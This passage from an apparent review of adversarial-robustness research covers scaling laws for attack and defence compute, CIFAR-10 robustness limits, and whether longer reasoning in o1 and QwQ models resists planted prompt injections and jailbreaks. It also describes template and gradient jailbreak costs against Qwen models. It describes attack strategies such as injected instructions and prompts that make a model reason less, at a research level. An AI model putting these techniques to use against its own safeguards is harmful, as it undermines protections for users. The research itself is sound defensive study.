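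For each model size, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack computation $A$ needed for a 2% success rate against the defence computation $D$. On logarithmic axes, every line had a slope below 1. A slope of 0.5, for example, would mean that $A$ grows as $D^{0.5}$, so a defender who used 100 times as much computation would force the attacker to use only 10 times as much. The slopes were even less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

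Larger models shifted the whole line in the defender's favour. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues, but this extrapolates beyond the model sizes they tested. A more efficient attack would also shift the lines in the attacker's favour.

### A fitted limit on CIFAR-10

On images, adversarial training helps, but scaling it up looks extremely expensive. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. They used adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. For artificial images as good as real ones, one of their fitted laws is

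$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is now the number of training images, and the fit determines the other constants. Poorer images raise $B$ and $E$. As the network and the dataset grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but $E$ stays. Converted to accuracy, this puts the limit near 90%. The researchers estimated that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

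Their best network reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. The previous record for robust accuracy was about 71%.

To see whether people would do better, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled this network. They averaged about 64%, about 25 points lower than on the unmodified versions. If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. With GPT-4 as a fourth judge, the team concluded that 727 of the images no longer clearly showed the labelled object, and some clearly showed something else. Without those 727 images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%.

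Perturbations of this size can therefore change the correct answer, so part of the measured failure isn't a lack of robustness. The distances Yang and colleagues measured don't rule this out, because a blurry image of a horse can change into one that people would call a different animal without matching any other image in the dataset. This effect can't explain CLIP's collapse in accuracy, which occurred with perturbations only a quarter of this size.

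The agreement between 90.46% and the fitted limit is weaker evidence than it appears, because only three people took part, the attack targeted a network and not human vision, and the limit was extrapolated from one family of networks whose robust accuracy was well below that limit.

Later work has improved on some of these results without solving the problem. For CIFAR-10 under an L2 budget of 0.5, *VanillaBench* lists a network with 87.28% robust accuracy and 95.51% clean accuracy. That budget is much tighter than an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which allows changes with an L2 norm of up to 1.74. At 8/255, robust networks still had clean accuracy 4.8 to 7.8 points lower than ordinary networks with the same architecture. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) still described robustness as unsolved even on CIFAR-10.

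### More computation when answering

A model can also spend more computation on each answer by reasoning longer. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this with o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. They did no adversarial training for the tasks.

Each prompt contained an arithmetic problem and a marked passage that the model had to ignore. The attacker wrote the passage to try to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. Longer passages and more attempts made the attack stronger. At any fixed strength, attack success tended towards zero as the model reasoned longer.

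In some cases, the attack success rate rose and then fell as the model reasoned more. With very little reasoning, attacks meant to make the model output seven times the correct answer failed, and Zaremba and colleagues think the model lacked the computation to follow the attacker's pattern. An attack can therefore fail because the model has low ability, not only because it is robust.

More reasoning did not help in several other cases:

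- When the rules were ambiguous, attackers could rephrase a harmful request until it was unclear whether answering broke the policy.
- Some prompts made the model reason less, which left it easier to attack. This worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
- Some long reasoning was unproductive. At nearly every effort setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of answers with the most reasoning than on typical ones. Confusing inputs could cause both the long reasoning and the errors, so this doesn't prove that the extra reasoning did the harm.

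Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in open-weight models. Raising QwQ-32B's reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted instructions it ignored from about 35% to 75%. Longer reasoning brought no clear gain on harmful requests.

The result reversed when Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning text instead of the final answer, which matters if an attacker can read the reasoning. For a 14-billion-parameter model, robustness fell from about 90% to below 20%. If each token independently has a chance $p$ of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one of $L$ tokens does so is $1-(1-p)^L$. With $p$ at one in 10,000, this is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. The harm depends on the attacker's goal, since a model may mention a planted instruction in its reasoning and then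 refuse to follow it.

Longer reasoning can lower accuracy even without an attacker. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that as reasoning grew longer, accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic but fell on tasks built to expose this problem.

Extra reasoning helped less against attacks on images. McDonald and colleagues report that it lowered the success rate of one set of attacked images against a version of o1 only from 46% to 39%. They argue that a model can't reason its way to the right answer if the attack has already corrupted what it sees. To test this, they told models to ignore text in an image while an attacker perturbed the image to make them repeat that text. The instruction didn't protect ordinary LLaVA. With a FARE encoder, it barely changed the attacker's loss after 300 steps, from 7.0 to 7.2 (a higher loss means the attack is further from its goal). With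 ΔCLIP and a language model also trained on attacked images, it raised the loss from 12.4 to 21.1.

These figures average only two runs, but a second experiment is consistent with them. Longer reasoning added little robustness to a 20-billion-parameter image-text model until McDonald and colleagues adversarially fine-tuned its image encoder.

### Reporting the cost of an attack

Success rates at a fixed number of attempts don't show how much effort an attack takes. If an attack succeeds against one model on the first attempt and against another on the tenth, a ten-attempt test gives both a success rate of 100%. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, June 2026) proposed plotting attack success against the computation the attacker has used. One summary of the curve is the average computation at which half of the attacks have succeeded.

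They measured this for three Qwen2.5 models on a set of harmful requests that models should refuse. The attacks rewrite or add to a request, so they test resistance to manipulation more broadly than surface perturbations do. The table compares a gradient-based attack with one that applies ready-made templates, and gives computation in trillions of operations.

| Model size | Gradient attack: computation for 50% success | Gradient attack: success within ten steps | Template attack: computation for 50% success | Template attack: success within ten steps |
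|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

The gradient attack took 20 times as much compute against the largest model as against the smallest. Most of that increase comes from model size, because the largest model has 14 times as many parameters and each attack step therefore takes about 14 times as much compute. The attack's lower success rate against larger models is better evidence that they were more robust.

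A sensible attacker would still use the templates. Against the largest model, the templates reached 50% success with about a seventeenth of the operations the gradient attack needed, and their success rate barely fell as models got larger. The operation count leaves out the human effort of writing the templates, which attackers can share and reuse.

### Separating size from breadth

Few of these experiments test whether broad training makes a model robust. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, so Howe and colleagues varied size but not breadth. Bartoldson and colleagues added millions of images, but all of them showed the same ten classes. Comparisons of released models include differences in breadth, but larger models are usually also trained on more data and more varied tasks, with different methods.

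*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) partly separates the effect of training data from that of model size in 36 vision models. The tests used colour changes, overlaid patterns, corruptions and artistic renditions, but did not search for the worst change to each image. When the fit included only training data, a tenfold increase in data lowered the failure rate by 3.16 percentage points. When the fit also included model size, the same increase lowered it by only 0.46 points, while a tenfold increase in parameters lowered it by 12.53 points.

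The gap between the two estimates follows from how size and data vary together. If a tenfold increase in data goes with an increase of $s$ in the base-10 logarithm of model size, then

$$3.16 \approx 0.46 + 12.53\,s,$$

which gives $s \approx 0.22$. Models with ten times the data had about 1.6 times as many parameters on average, and that difference accounts for most of the apparent benefit of data.

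Accounting for model size isn't enough, because the number of images is a poor measure of their variety. The largest DINOv2 model, trained on 142 million curated images, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. SigLIP models came close after training on roughly 155 times as many images. The two families also differ in training method, so curation alone may not explain the result.

Large-scale adversarial training also confounds model size with dataset size. Zaremba and colleagues describe a 2024 project by Zeyu Wang and colleagues that reached 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation size of 4/255, more than 10 points above earlier work. The project scaled up the model and the dataset together, training a network of about a billion parameters on about 5 billion examples.

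An experiment on breadth would fix the number of parameters, training examples and total computation, then vary how many domains or tasks the examples come from. It would train models with and without adversarial training and run the same adaptive attacks on all of them. The multi-task experiments on street scenes and rooms come closest to this design, but on a much smaller scale.
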